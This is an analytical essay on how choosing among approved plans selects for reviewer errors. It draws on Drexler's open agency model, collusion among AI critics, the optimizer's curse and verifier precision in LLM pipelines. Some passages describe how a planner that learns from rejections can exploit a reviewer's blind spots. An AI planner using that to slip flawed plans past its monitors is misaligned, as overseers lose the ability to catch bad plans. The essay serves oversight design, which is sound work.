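# How choosing among approved plans selects for reviewer errors

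## Plans, reviewers and false passes

Many organisations separate the people who draw up plans from the people who approve them. An engineering firm submits a bridge design to a building authority, a drug company submits a trial protocol to an ethics board, and a programmer submits a change to a colleague and a set of automated tests. Similarly, in some designs for AI systems, one model proposes plans, a second model or a person judges them, and only a plan that passes can go ahead. The separation guards against the planner's mistakes and bad intentions, since every plan has to satisfy a reviewer who did not write it.

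Reviewers make errors, so some bad plans get through. If the planner submits a single plan and the reviewer passes it, the chance that the plan is bad depends on the general quality of the planner's work and the reviewer's skill. This gets more complicated when the planner submits hundreds of plans, gets many approved and then picks one to carry out. Often nobody checks that final choice. The planner may pick bad plans no more often than their share of the approvals would suggest, or it may disproportionately pick plans that passed only because the reviewer missed something. The problem is to determine which happens, and how fast the risk grows as the planner searches harder.

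### Drexler's open agency model

*The Open Agency Model* (Eric Drexler, 2023) gives the arrangement a general form for AI. Drexler contrasts it with the older idea of a unitary agent, a single system that holds its own goals, forms plans internally and acts on them, so that people must either trust it or overpower it. In an open agency, people give goals as prompts to several generative models, which return a variety of plans. Independent critics compare and evaluate the plans, and most are discarded. Task-focused agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while monitors watch the results and call for revisions. Drexler has in mind work like building a factory or developing a drug, and he concedes that a unitary agent may drive a car perfectly well. He also stresses that these are roles, and that one very capable model could in principle fill all of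 them.

His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) is more specific about who does what. AI models compete to propose plans and critiques. Humans choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents execute the plan. Other systems check budgets, milestones and legal compliance, and report to people.

In the 2023 essay, Drexler expects this separation, together with small steps and greater transparency, to make imperfect alignment techniques (methods for getting an AI system to do what people intend) more effective and failures less catastrophic. This is partly because a planner has to write its plan down for another component to act on, so critics can read it and reject it if the planner explains it poorly. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his essays, goes beyond these fairly modest expectations and claims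 that trustworthy results can come from the structure of tasks and oversight even when no single component is reliable.

Most of Drexler's supporting argument concerns collusion, the worry that clever planners and critics will conspire against the people they serve. He answers that collusion is fragile when there are many participants, when they differ in training and objectives, when they can communicate only through narrow channels, and when a single defector can spoil the scheme, as one critic might by exposing a misleading plan. He bases this on elementary game theory and an analogy with auditors and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), not experiments. This is a reasonable answer to collusion, but a reviewer can also pass a bad plan when nobody is colluding. Diverse critics then help only to the extent that they miss different flaws.

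In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith treats open agency as one way to build more transparent agents from opaque parts, and compares it to a corporation whose internal memos actually drive its behaviour. His two main doubts are that a system forced to think in terms humans can follow may be unable to reach the highest levels of capability, and that even if it can, a less legible system may be faster and cheaper to build. His best guess is that open agency will eventually have significant drawbacks, but may still be worth using at least some of the time.

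### Bad plans and how they pass

The *planner* is the person or system that generates candidate plans and chooses which approved plan goes forward. The *reviewer* is the person, test or model that approves or rejects each plan. A panel of critics counts as one reviewer if it returns a single verdict.

A *bad plan* is a plan the reviewer would reject if it saw and understood everything relevant. A sound plan that fails through bad luck is not bad in this sense, and neither is a shoddy plan that a lax reviewer fully understands and still approves. Lax standards are a separate problem. A test suite can't understand a program, so when the reviewer is a test suite, a program is bad if the people who wrote the tests would reject it after seeing everything it does. Every plan that is not bad counts as good.

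A *false pass* is a bad plan that the reviewer approves. Some false passes are accidents, as when a tired inspector skips a page. Others come from a *blind spot*, a kind of flaw that the reviewer systematically misses. An inspector who checks every bridge for load but never thinks about corrosion will pass the same corroding bridge repeatedly.

Two easily confused rates describe how often this happens. The *false-pass rate* is the share of bad plans that the reviewer approves. The *bad share of approvals* is the share of approved plans that are bad, and it is the rate that anyone about to carry out an approved plan needs.

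### One thousand plans

Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, of which 100 are bad. The reviewer passes 80% of the good plans and 5% of the bad ones, so it approves 720 good plans and 5 bad ones. The false-pass rate is 5 in 100, or 5%. The bad share of approvals is 5 in 725, or about 0.7%. Before review, a plan picked at random had a 10% chance of being bad, so the reviewer has cut that risk by a factor of more than 14.

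The general rule is simplest in odds. If a fraction *b* of plans is bad, and the reviewer passes a fraction *f* of bad plans and a fraction *g* of good ones, then

odds that an approved plan is bad = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *f*/*g*.

In the example, that is 1/9 × 1/16, or 1 to 144. Besides the false-pass rate *f*, the formula has two other quantities, and these can change the result a lot even if *f* stays the same.

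| 1,000 plans submitted | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | False-pass rate | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bad; reviewer passes 80% of good plans | 720 | 5 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 500 bad; reviewer passes 80% of good plans | 400 | 25 | 5% | 5.9% |
| 900 bad; reviewer passes 80% of good plans | 80 | 45 | 5% | 36% |
| 100 bad; reviewer passes 20% of good plans | 180 | 5 | 5% | 2.7% |

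When a reviewer misses 5% of bad plans, assuming that 5% of approved plans are bad overstates the true share about sevenfold in the first row and understates it about sevenfold in the third. In the last row, the reviewer has become stricter and rejects many more good plans but catches no more bad ones, so a larger share of the approved plans is bad than before.

Adding a second reviewer with the same pass rates can also either raise or lower the share of bad plans among those approved. If the two reviewers make independent errors, 576 good plans and an average of 0.25 bad plans pass both reviews, and the bad share drops to about 0.04%. If both reviewers wrongly approve the same five bad plans, but their mistaken rejections of good plans remain independent, 576 good plans and all 5 bad ones pass. The bad share is then 0.9%, slightly higher than with one reviewer. Drexler's insistence on diverse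 critics matters a great deal here, and it concerns what the critics overlook more than how many there are.

In practice, nobody knows these numbers as exactly as in the example. An approved bad plan looks like any other approved plan, at least until somebody carries it out. An organisation can estimate its false-pass rate by slipping known bad plans into the queue, but this only tests for flaws that somebody has thought of. Carlsmith raises a related worry about reviewing systems more capable than their reviewers. Teams of weaker but trusted AI models might do some of the evaluating, but he leaves open how wide a capability gap they could handle. He is especially worried that people may not notice when their ability to evaluate begins to fail. The false-pass rate would then rise while everyone kept using the old estimate.

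### Three ways of choosing

The 0.7% figure applies to the whole pool of approved plans, but only one plan goes forward. Whether that plan's risk is higher than 0.7% depends on how it is chosen.

If the planner picks at random among the approved plans, the risk of choosing a bad one is exactly the bad share of approvals, 0.7%. This makes random choice the natural baseline, though few organisations would choose a factory design this way.

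Many reviewers give a mark as well as a verdict, so the planner could choose *by the reviewer's score*, taking the plan with the highest mark. Eli, a commenter on an online forum, sketched an AI assistant of this type, in which a simulator generates hundreds or perhaps millions of plans that would achieve a goal and a model of the human user ranks them. Drexler's own arrangement is roughly of this type too, since humans choose the plan by relying on their advisers' evaluations and the planner has no say. The risk then depends on where the false passes rank. If all five scored just above the pass mark, taking the top plan avoids them and the risk falls below 0.7%. If they passed because the reviewer greatly overrated them, they may be at or near the top. The *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate, is a reason to take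 the second possibility seriously.

The third way is *by the planner's criterion*, which might be cost, speed, expected profit or some private aim. The planner ranks the approved plans by this criterion and takes the one that ranks highest. Most contractors and managers choose this way, usually without bad intent. When the criterion is unrelated to the flaws that the reviewer missed, the risk stays at 0.7%.

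However the choice is made, the risk exceeds 0.7% exactly when an individual bad approved plan is, on average, more likely to be chosen than an individual good one. If each of the five false passes is ten times as likely to be chosen as each good plan, the five together count as much as 50 good plans. Since there are 720 actual good plans, the risk is 50 in 770, or 6.5%. The reviewer behaves the same way in either case, so an accurate report of its error rates would show no change.

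### Two kinds of search power

*Search power* covers how many plans the planner can consider and how well it can target plans with a wanted property. These affect the risk in different ways, although people often refer to both as "searching harder".

In the example, one plan in 200 is a false pass. If each plan is a separate draw from the same source, a planner that considers 20 plans has about a 10% chance of having any false pass among its approvals. With 1,000 plans the chance is over 99%, and with 10,000 the planner can expect about 50 false passes among 7,250 approvals. False passes still make up 0.7% of approvals, so choosing at random is no riskier than before. But a planner whose way of choosing favours false passes will now almost always have one available. A larger pool also contains more extreme plans, which introduces *extremal Goodhart*, where a measure that tracks value on ordinary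 options stops tracking it on the extreme ones that strong search reaches.

If one plan in a million has some unusual property, a planner that generates plans blindly needs about a million attempts to find one, while a planner that aims for the property and knows how to build it in needs only one. Generating more plans is a weak substitute for this knowledge, because picking one plan out of 1,000 supplies at most about 10 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), and each further bit requires twice as many plans.

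A planner can also change the pool of approved plans by learning from past rejections. Suppose it stops submitting the kinds of plan the reviewer rejects. It still submits 100 bad plans in every 1,000, but 40 of them now fall in the reviewer's blind spots and pass. The false-pass rate rises from 5% to 40%, and the bad share of approvals from 0.7% to 5.3%, even though the reviewer and its standards haven't changed. A false-pass rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and the plans submitted, so a rate measured on last year's plans may not hold for this year's. Choosing at random among the approved plans doesn't prevent this increase, because it happens before the choice.

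Some of Drexler's precautions against collusion would slow this learning. He recommends narrow communication between components and fixed models that treat each problem as new, which would give a planner little chance to study its reviewer's record. But a fixed reviewer also keeps its blind spots, and a planner that could predict the reviewer's verdicts would not need the record. The risk can also fall if the planner understands what the reviewer actually wants and tries to provide it. Such a planner might submit 10 bad plans in 1,000 instead of 100, and the share of approved plans that are bad would fall to about 0.06%.

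### Selection without deceit

An ordinary preference for cheap plans can bring false passes to the top, even if the planner is not trying to sneak anything past the reviewer. Suppose an engineering team generates plans for a factory, sends them to a reviewer and ranks the approved ones by cost. Five of the approved plans leave out necessary work on the foundations, and the reviewer did not notice. Leaving out the work saves money, so these five tend to be near the cheap end of the list, and the team picks one of them in good faith, not knowing that it is bad.

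This only requires a flaw that the reviewer misses and that improves the plan's rank on the planner's criterion. Such flaws are probably common for criteria like cost and speed, because skipping tests saves time and ignoring side effects saves money. But a team that ranked approved plans by foundation thickness would push those same five plans towards the bottom and end up with a risk below 0.7%.

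Review removes most of the plans that are cheap because of an obvious omission, so an unusually cheap plan that passes is either efficient or missing something the reviewer could not see. If real savings are plentiful, the cheapest approved plan is still probably a good one. In a mature field, where everyone has already found the real savings, a price far below the rest justifies a second review, preferably by someone else.

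## How the way of choosing changes the risk

In the base example, 10% of plans are bad, and the reviewer approves 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Each submitted plan therefore has a 72% chance of being good and approved, a 0.5% chance of being bad and approved (a false pass), and a 27.5% chance of being rejected. These three numbers and the planner's way of choosing determine how the risk changes as the number of submitted plans, *N*, grows.

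### Whether a false pass exists

A single plan has a 99.5% chance of not being a false pass. If the plans are independent, the chance that none of them is a false pass is 0.995 multiplied by itself *N* times, so

chance of at least one false pass = 1 − 0.995^*N*.

The chance of having at least one false pass is 4.9% for 10 plans, 39% for 100 and 99.3% for 1,000. It reaches 50% at about 138 plans. A planner that always carried out a false pass when it had one would face exactly this risk, which is the worst case for any given number of independent plans.

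Real plans are often not independent. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans by making 100 small variations on each of 10 designs, and all variations on a design share the same flaws and get the same verdict. The chance of any false pass is then only 4.9%, the same as with 10 plans, but each bad design that passes produces 100 false passes. The average number of false passes is still five, as it is with 1,000 independent plans. Variations on the same design therefore raise the chance of finding a reviewer error by less than their number suggests.

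### Random choice

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for random choice. The setting is a language model that generates *N* candidate answers and a verifier, such as a set of unit tests or another model, that accepts or rejects each one. The system submits a random accepted answer, and it fails if the verifier accepts none. If *a* is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, then

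chance of submitting a correct answer = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar calls this the precision ceiling because more candidates push the success rate towards it but never past it. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer.

In the base example, *a* is 0.72 and *s* is 0.725, so the ceiling is 99.3%. With one plan, the planner carries out a good plan 72% of the time and a bad one 0.5% of the time, and has nothing to carry out the remaining 27.5% of the time. With two plans, these figures become 91.8%, 0.64% and 7.6%. By ten plans, the planner almost always has a plan to carry out, and the risk has leveled off at 0.69%. The risk rises only because the planner has a plan to carry out more often. When it does carry one out, the plan is bad 0.69% of the time for every *N*.

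Iyengar proves this by having each plan arrive at a random time. Choosing at random among the approved plans is then the same as taking the first approved plan to arrive. The reviewer has rejected every plan that came before it, but if the plans are independent, those rejections don't affect the chance that this one is good. The chosen plan is therefore an ordinary draw from the approved plans, however many candidates there were.

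Generating more plans therefore makes random choice neither riskier nor safer. When 900 plans in 1,000 are bad, the chance of carrying out a good plan is at most 64%, and a planner that generates a million plans and picks at random from the approved ones still carries out a bad one 36% of the time. Many of the approved plans are good, but picking at random doesn't favor them over the bad ones.

Two other papers reach the same ceiling for a system that generates answers one at a time and stops at the first one accepted. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the generator's own accuracy from the ceiling and call the difference the verifier gain. In the base example, review improves the plans from 90% good to 99.3% good, a gain of 9.3 percentage points. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that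 such a system needs 1/*s* attempts on average, about 1.4 here. They also work out how far it falls short of a perfect chooser. When nothing limits how far the system may depart from the generator's usual output, their formula comes to

(share of bad plans) × (1 − share of good plans × *J*/*s*),

where *J* is the gap between the reviewer's pass rates for good and bad plans. With *J* at 0.75, this is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.75/0.725), or 0.69% again.

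### Taking the top-ranked plan

Now let every approved plan have a value on the planner's criterion, and let the planner take the plan with the highest value. Suppose that this plan has value *y*. All the others lie below *y*, but that doesn't reveal whether the winner is good or bad. The only relevant evidence is how common bad and good plans are at *y* itself. A *density* measures this: it says how thickly plans of one kind are packed around a given value. So

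odds that the chosen plan is bad = base odds × (density of bad plans at *y* ÷ density of good plans at *y*),

where the base odds are the odds for the whole pool of approvals, 1 to 144. As the number of approved plans grows, the winning value climbs, and the ratio of densities at the very top of the ranking decides the outcome.

This adapts another of Iyengar's results, on choosing by the reviewer's score. There, the system submits the answer that the verifier scores highest, and the chance that it is correct converges to the share of correct answers at the top of the score range. The adaptation replaces the verifier's score with the planner's criterion and considers only approved plans. The proof still works because it needs only independent candidates that are each either good or bad and each have a value, regardless of who assigned it.

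Suppose that good approved plans follow a normal distribution on the planner's criterion, and that false passes follow the same distribution shifted up by one standard deviation. At *y* standard deviations above the average good plan, the ratio of the false-pass density to the good-plan density is *e*^(*y* − 1/2). When *y* is 0, the ratio is about 0.6, so a plan there is slightly safer than the pool as a whole. At three standard deviations, the ratio is 12 and the chance that the plan is bad is 7.8%. At five, the ratio is 90 and the chance is 38%.

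The best of a thousand approved plans usually lies a little more than three standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about five, and the best of a billion a little more than six. The fourth column of this table is an average over the places where the top plan might fall. The other columns repeat the calculation for different shifts.

| Approved plans | False passes rank 1 SD lower | No difference | False passes rank 1 SD higher | False passes rank 2 SD higher |
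|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.7% | 5.5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 11% | 53% |
| 1 million | 0.003% | 0.7% | 38% | 99% |
| 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.7% | 69% | 99.9% |

If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the planner's choice is as risky as a random one. A longer search makes the choice safer if false passes rank lower and more dangerous if they rank higher, even though the reviewer's error rates are identical in all four columns.

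The fourth column grows fairly slowly. Going from a thousand approved plans to a million multiplies the odds of a bad choice by about five, and going from a million to a billion multiplies them by less than four. A planner that searches only by generating more plans must generate a thousand times as many for each of these steps.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that values are normally distributed. Suppose instead that they follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of plans above a given value falls by the same proportion with each extra unit of value. If false passes again rank one standard deviation higher, the ratio of densities near the top stays at *e*, about 2.7, and the risk levels off at 1.9% as the planner considers more plans.

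False passes can also dominate the top ranks without ranking higher on average. Suppose the scores of good plans and false passes are normally distributed with the same average, but the false passes have one and a half times the standard deviation. The chosen plan is then bad about 11% of the time when there are a thousand approved plans and about 95% of the time when there are a million. An organisation that compared the average costs of its good plans and known bad ones would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that choosing the cheapest was safe.

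### Why small searches predict large ones badly

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the large-search limit with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As a bar moves down from above the whole ranking, the curve plots the share of all good plans above the bar against the share of all bad plans above it. The curve's slope at any point equals the ratio of good to bad density at that height, a standard fact that *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) sets out. The slope where the curve begins is therefore the ratio at the very top of the ranking.

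Dorner and colleagues prove that if a system submits its top-scoring answer, its accuracy as the number of candidates grows without limit depends only on this starting slope and the share of the generator's answers that are correct. If the curve starts at the origin, the odds of a bad choice approach the base odds divided by the slope. With base odds of 1 to 144 and a slope of 1/10, they approach 10 to 144, a probability of 6.5%.

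They also prove that adding candidates never lowers accuracy if the curve is concave, which means that good answers never become relatively less common further up the ranking. The second column of the table is an example. When false passes rank one standard deviation higher, the curve bends the other way and its starting slope is zero, so the risk approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows.

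A planner also runs this risk if it sets a high bar and takes the first approved plan that clears it. Dorner and colleagues find that as the bar rises, this method approaches the same limit as ranking a finished pool. In the example with a shift of one standard deviation, a planner that waits for an approved plan three standard deviations above the average good one will look at about 670 approved plans on average, and its choice will be bad 10.5% of the time. A manager who says "take the first approved design under this price" is selecting in much the same way as one who asks for the cheapest design.

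Organisations can learn little about the starting slope from small searches. With two approved plans, the risk depends only on how often a bad plan outranks a good one, averaged over the whole ranking. In the same example, a bad plan outranks a good one 76% of the time, and the chosen plan is bad 1.0% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a random choice. Few organisations could detect that difference in their records, yet with a thousand approved plans the chosen plan is bad 11% of the time.

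Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any score whose accuracy stays below 100% in the limit, and any pool size up to which somebody has observed its performance, there are two other scores that perform almost identically up to that size. As the pool grows further, one approaches perfect accuracy and the other approaches zero. For example, suppose one approved plan in a million has a hidden flaw that ranks it above every sound plan. A pool of a thousand approved plans has about a 0.1% chance of containing such a plan. In a pool of ten million, the chance is over 99.99%, and the planner will choose the flawed plan. A long, clean record of choosing from pools of a thousand would have given almost no warning of this.

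### What moves false passes up the ranking

The factory team's false passes ranked higher because omitting foundation work saved money, and the table shows how large such a saving must be to affect the risk noticeably. Suppose that good approved designs cost $50 million on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and that the omission saves $2 million. If the designs are otherwise alike, the false passes are one standard deviation cheaper on average, and the cheapest of a thousand approved designs is bad about 11% of the time. If the omission saves only $200,000, the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation and the risk is just under 1%, hardly more than with random choice.

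The risk therefore depends on how large the saving is relative to the ordinary spread of costs. Suppose everyone in the industry adopts the same efficient methods, and the standard deviation falls to $1 million. The same $2 million omission now saves two standard deviations, and the cheapest of a thousand approved designs is bad 53% of the time. The risk rises even though the reviewer and the corner-cutting haven't changed, because sound plans vary less in cost and are less likely to undercut a plan with the omission.

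Sometimes the planner's criterion differs more openly from the reviewer's aims. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) gives the example of a financial consultant who looks for investments for a client. The client wants high interest rates, while the consultant prefers products that pay a commission. If products with hidden charges pay the best commissions and the client doesn't spot the charges, the consultant will tend to favour those products among the acceptable ones. A commission unrelated to the hidden charges would not cause this harm, however selfish the consultant was.

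Economists study this sort of arrangement as delegation. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, consider a principal who decides which projects to permit and an agent with different preferences who chooses one. The principal can check the chosen project but doesn't know what else was available. In the version that *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) describes, the agent proposes a single option, and the principal accepts it if it belongs to a set announced in advance. An agent that knows this set can propose its favourite plan from the set, which is the same plan it would have got by submitting every plan and picking from those approved.

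*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies an agent that draws *N* options and proposes the one it likes best among those the principal will accept. For example, companies planning a merger look for a structure that the regulator will allow and propose one that benefits themselves. The paper proves that the principal can set a minimum quality that guarantees at least half the value it would expect from examining all *N* options itself and taking the best, however badly the two sides' interests conflict.

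The reasoning is easiest to see if the bar is half the expected value of the best option. When several options clear the bar, the agent may choose the one the principal likes least, but even that one is worth at least the bar. When only one option clears it, the agent must choose it, and the principal gets its full value. Together, these two cases give the guarantee.

Both steps require the principal to judge the value of the proposed option correctly. A false pass violates this condition, because the plan appears to clear the bar while its real value may be far below it. So the guarantee limits the damage from plans that are acceptable but not what the reviewer would have chosen, but it does not protect against plans the reviewer has misunderstood. Raising the bar may not help either, if the reviewer would miss the flaw however high the bar is set.

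Kleinberg and Kleinberg offer an idea that can be useful here. When the principal can also see how good an option is for the agent, and its value to the agent is independent of its value to the principal, they require more value for the principal as the agent's benefit rises. An option that is extremely good for the agent must then be extremely good for the principal too. This improves the guarantee from a half to about three quarters.

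An organisation could apply the same idea to its review by examining plans more closely the higher they rank on the planner's criterion. Suppose an extra review catches 90% of the false passes near the top and rejects almost no good plans. With a shift of one standard deviation, the risk falls from 11% to about 1% among a thousand approved plans, and from 69% to about 16% among a billion. The risk does not fall if the extra reviewer has the same blind spot as the first.

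### Passes that took many attempts

The analysis so far has assumed that the share of bad plans among those submitted is known. In practice it varies by task, and often nobody knows it in advance. The number of attempts is then evidence about whether an approved plan is good.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, study this in the training of language models on mathematics. The model attempts a problem repeatedly, a verifier checks the attempts, and training reinforces an answer that passed. Let *α* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *ε* the verifier's false-pass rate, and suppose that every correct answer passes. The chance that an answer which passed is wrong is then

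(1 − *α*)*ε* ÷ (*α* + (1 − *α*)*ε*).

The share of approved plans that are bad is the chance that a plan is bad and passes, divided by the chance that any plan passes. If 1% of bad plans pass review, about 1% of approved plans are bad when half of all plans are good. That share rises to 8% when one plan in ten is good, 50% when one in a hundred is, and 91% when one in a thousand is.

*N* doesn't appear in this formula. If the planner already knows *α*, a hundred rejections before the first approval don't change the risk, for the same reason as under random choice. But if *α* is uncertain, a long run of rejections suggests that good plans are rare on this task, which makes the eventual approval less trustworthy.

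Suppose a task is equally likely to be easy, with half of all plans good, or hard, with one plan in a thousand good. The reviewer passes every good plan and 1% of bad ones, so a plan has a 50.5% chance of passing on the easy task and a 1.1% chance on the hard one. If the first plan passes, the task is almost certainly easy, and the plan has only a 2.9% chance of being bad. If the first pass comes on the fifth attempt, the chance that the plan is bad is 24%. On the tenth attempt it is 83%, because an easy task would very rarely produce nine rejections in a row. With further rejections it approaches 91%, the chance that a passing plan is bad when the task is known to be hard.

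Rao and colleagues prove that if all values of *α* are equally likely beforehand, the expected chance that the first pass is false rises with each attempt needed to reach it. They also give a simpler estimate, which treats the observed pass rate of one in *N* as the true rate and puts the chance of a false pass at (*N* − 1)*ε*/(1 − *ε*), up to a maximum of 1. With a false-pass rate *ε* of 1%, the estimate is 9% for a first pass on the tenth attempt and 100% for one on the hundredth. The 100% figure is an artefact of treating a single pass as an exact measurement, but the risk does rise with the number of attempts, and human graders in the same study found the same trend in real model answers.

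When the planner chooses at random among its approvals, a longer search raises the overall share of bad plans, even though the share for each task stays constant. This is because a longer search also produces approvals on tasks where a shorter one would have produced none, and those are mostly the hard tasks. In an equal mix of the easy and hard tasks above, 2.9% of the plans the planner carries out are bad with one plan per task, 9.5% with 10, 37% with 100, and 46% with 1,000. With 1,000, every task has an approved plan, and nearly all the approved plans on the hard tasks are false passes. Iyengar's formula gives the same answer when averaged over tasks, since each task has its own precision ceiling.

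An overall pass rate close to the reviewer's false-pass rate is a good reason to distrust everything that passed. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% false-pass rate and approves 12 plans out of 1,000. Bad plans alone would produce about ten approvals, so an estimated 83% of the approvals are false, though twelve is a small number to estimate from. To make this comparison, the reviewer has to know how many plans the planner tried, including any it discarded before submission after testing them against something like the reviewer's standards. Kleinberg and Kleinberg similarly note that their own rule requires the principal to know how many options the agent examined, but not how much the agent gains from the one it proposes.

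The argument has two weak points. First, Rao and colleagues assume that the false-pass rate is the same for every task, though they acknowledge that it isn't, since a lucky guess is much more likely to pass on a multiple-choice question than on an open one. If bad plans for hard tasks are also easier to recognise, a late approval is less suspicious than the formula implies. Second, the argument depends on successive attempts being draws from the same source. An engineer who fixes the underlying problem after each rejection may well produce a sound plan on the tenth attempt, but a planner that changes only what the reviewer complained about may be learning what the reviewer overlooks. The attempt count is not enough to tell these cases apart, so somebody has to look at what changed between attempts.

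### A limit that holds for any way of choosing

There is a simple upper bound on the risk that makes no assumptions about the planner's criterion. The planner can't choose a false pass unless at least one exists, and the chance that one exists is at most the sum of the chances for the individual plans. So

risk of carrying out a bad plan ≤ *N* × chance that a single plan is a false pass.

In the base example, the bound is *N* × 0.5%, which gives 1% for 2 plans, 5% for 10 and 50% for 100. It reaches 100% at 200 plans, so it is informative only when *N* is well below 200, or in general well below one divided by the chance that a single plan is a false pass.

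Iyengar proves a bound of this kind for random choice by comparing a real verifier with one that never accepts a wrong answer. The two systems make the same choice unless a wrong answer gets through, so their success rates can differ by at most the chance that this happens. With few candidates, an imperfect verifier is almost as good as one that never accepts a wrong answer. The same reasoning covers a planner that chooses by cost, by the reviewer's score or to cause harm. It also holds when plans are near-copies of one another, because adding up each plan's chance of being wrongly approved doesn't require independence.

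For large searches, the bound is usually far too pessimistic. With 1,000 approved plans and false passes that rank one standard deviation higher, the actual risk is 11%, but the bound exceeds 100% well before the search reaches that size. The bound is useful because it holds however false passes rank, which is normally the hardest thing to find out. If only one submitted plan in a million is a false pass, a planner can consider 10,000 plans and keep the risk at or below 1%, whatever its goal.

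That figure of one in a million has to describe the plans that the planner actually submits. False passes for the planner that learned from its rejections rose from 5 to 40 in every 1,000 plans, so the bound would reach 100% at 25 plans instead of 200. False-pass rates can also rise on unfamiliar plans, so each plan found by a wider search may be riskier than the ones on which the organisation measured its reviewer.

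## The optimizer's curse in review scores

If the planner picks the approved plan with the highest review score instead of the cheapest one, cutting corners to save money no longer moves a plan up the ranking. But every score contains some error, and the highest score is probably an overestimate.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its error averages zero.

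### Why the winning score is too high

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error. The middle estimate averages zero and the lowest −0.85, so the errors cancel out on average across the three, but the decision maker acts only on the highest.

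The expected overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It reaches about two with 30 options, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. After that it grows slowly, to about 3.2 with a thousand and 4.9 with a million.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof of the general result. The winner is the plan with the highest score, and the best plan is the one with the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is always at least as large. Which plan is best doesn't depend on the scores, so the best plan's overestimate averages zero, and the winner's averages zero or more. The errors don't have to be normal, independent or equally large.

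In examples like this, the expected overestimate is largest when the three options are equal, and it shrinks as the differences between them grow. If the options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected overestimate falls to 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Smith and Winkler published these overestimates in a 2007 correction, after a simulation error had led them to report 0.22 and 0.05. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly than their original paper suggested.

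Errors that all the scores share also matter less. If a reviewer overestimates demand for every factory design by the same amount, all scores are too high but their order stays the same. Only errors that differ between plans can change the ranking.

### How bad plans clear a pass mark

A pass mark also selects for upward errors, even when there is only one plan. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) is named for the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. A plan whose true value is below the pass mark can pass only if its score is too high by at least the difference.

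Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the typical size of this error. They study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions, test each rewrite on a small set of tasks and keep it if it scores better than the current version. In their example, a rewrite lowers performance by one noise unit, where a noise unit is the standard deviation of the measurement error. It passes only if the error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The average of a normal error, given that it is above 1, is the height of the normal curve at 1 divided by the area beyond it:

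0.242 ÷ 0.159 ≈ 1.53.

The average error was zero before the test, but it is 1.53 noise units among the rewrites that pass. Each of these rewrites does one unit of harm, yet on average they look like improvements of 0.53 units.

When the noise is the same for every plan, false passes tend to score just above the pass mark and below the good plans. By the same formula, a rewrite that does two units of harm passes only 2.3% of the time, and when it does, it looks 0.37 units better than the current version on average. A rewrite that brings a real improvement of one unit passes 84% of the time and then looks 1.29 units better on average.

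In Hu and Tang's experiments, a version of this calculation that also accounts for picking the best of four rewrites predicted the average overstatement well. With 16 test tasks, the improvements the systems accepted in their first round looked 9.1 percentage points larger than they were, and the calculation predicted 9.0. But its predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

### When the highest score is still the best choice

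Some critics think the optimizer's curse only causes disappointment. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the optimizer overestimates what its decisions will bring, but that the decisions themselves are not bad. If the top-scored plan turns out to be worth 80 instead of the predicted 90, it may still be the best plan available.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make this distinction precise for experiments that compare several treatments. They separate the overestimate of the winner's value from the *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the truly best option. In the example with three worthless options, the overestimate averages 0.85 and the regret is zero. Regret depends only on which option the decision maker picks, so a correction that lowers all the scores but keeps their order can't reduce it. In their simulations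 of two equally noisy treatments, choosing by the uncorrected scores gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments really differed.

A reviewer that only ranks plans also illustrates the critics' point. It gives no scores, so it can't overestimate any plan, but it leads to the same choice.

The critics are right when the scores are equally noisy and nobody had reason to expect more of one plan than of another before the review. If the errors are also normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected value. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that mostly warns about strong optimization, similarly concedes that picking the highest measurement is the best strategy, and will probably obtain a very high value, if the measure and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated.

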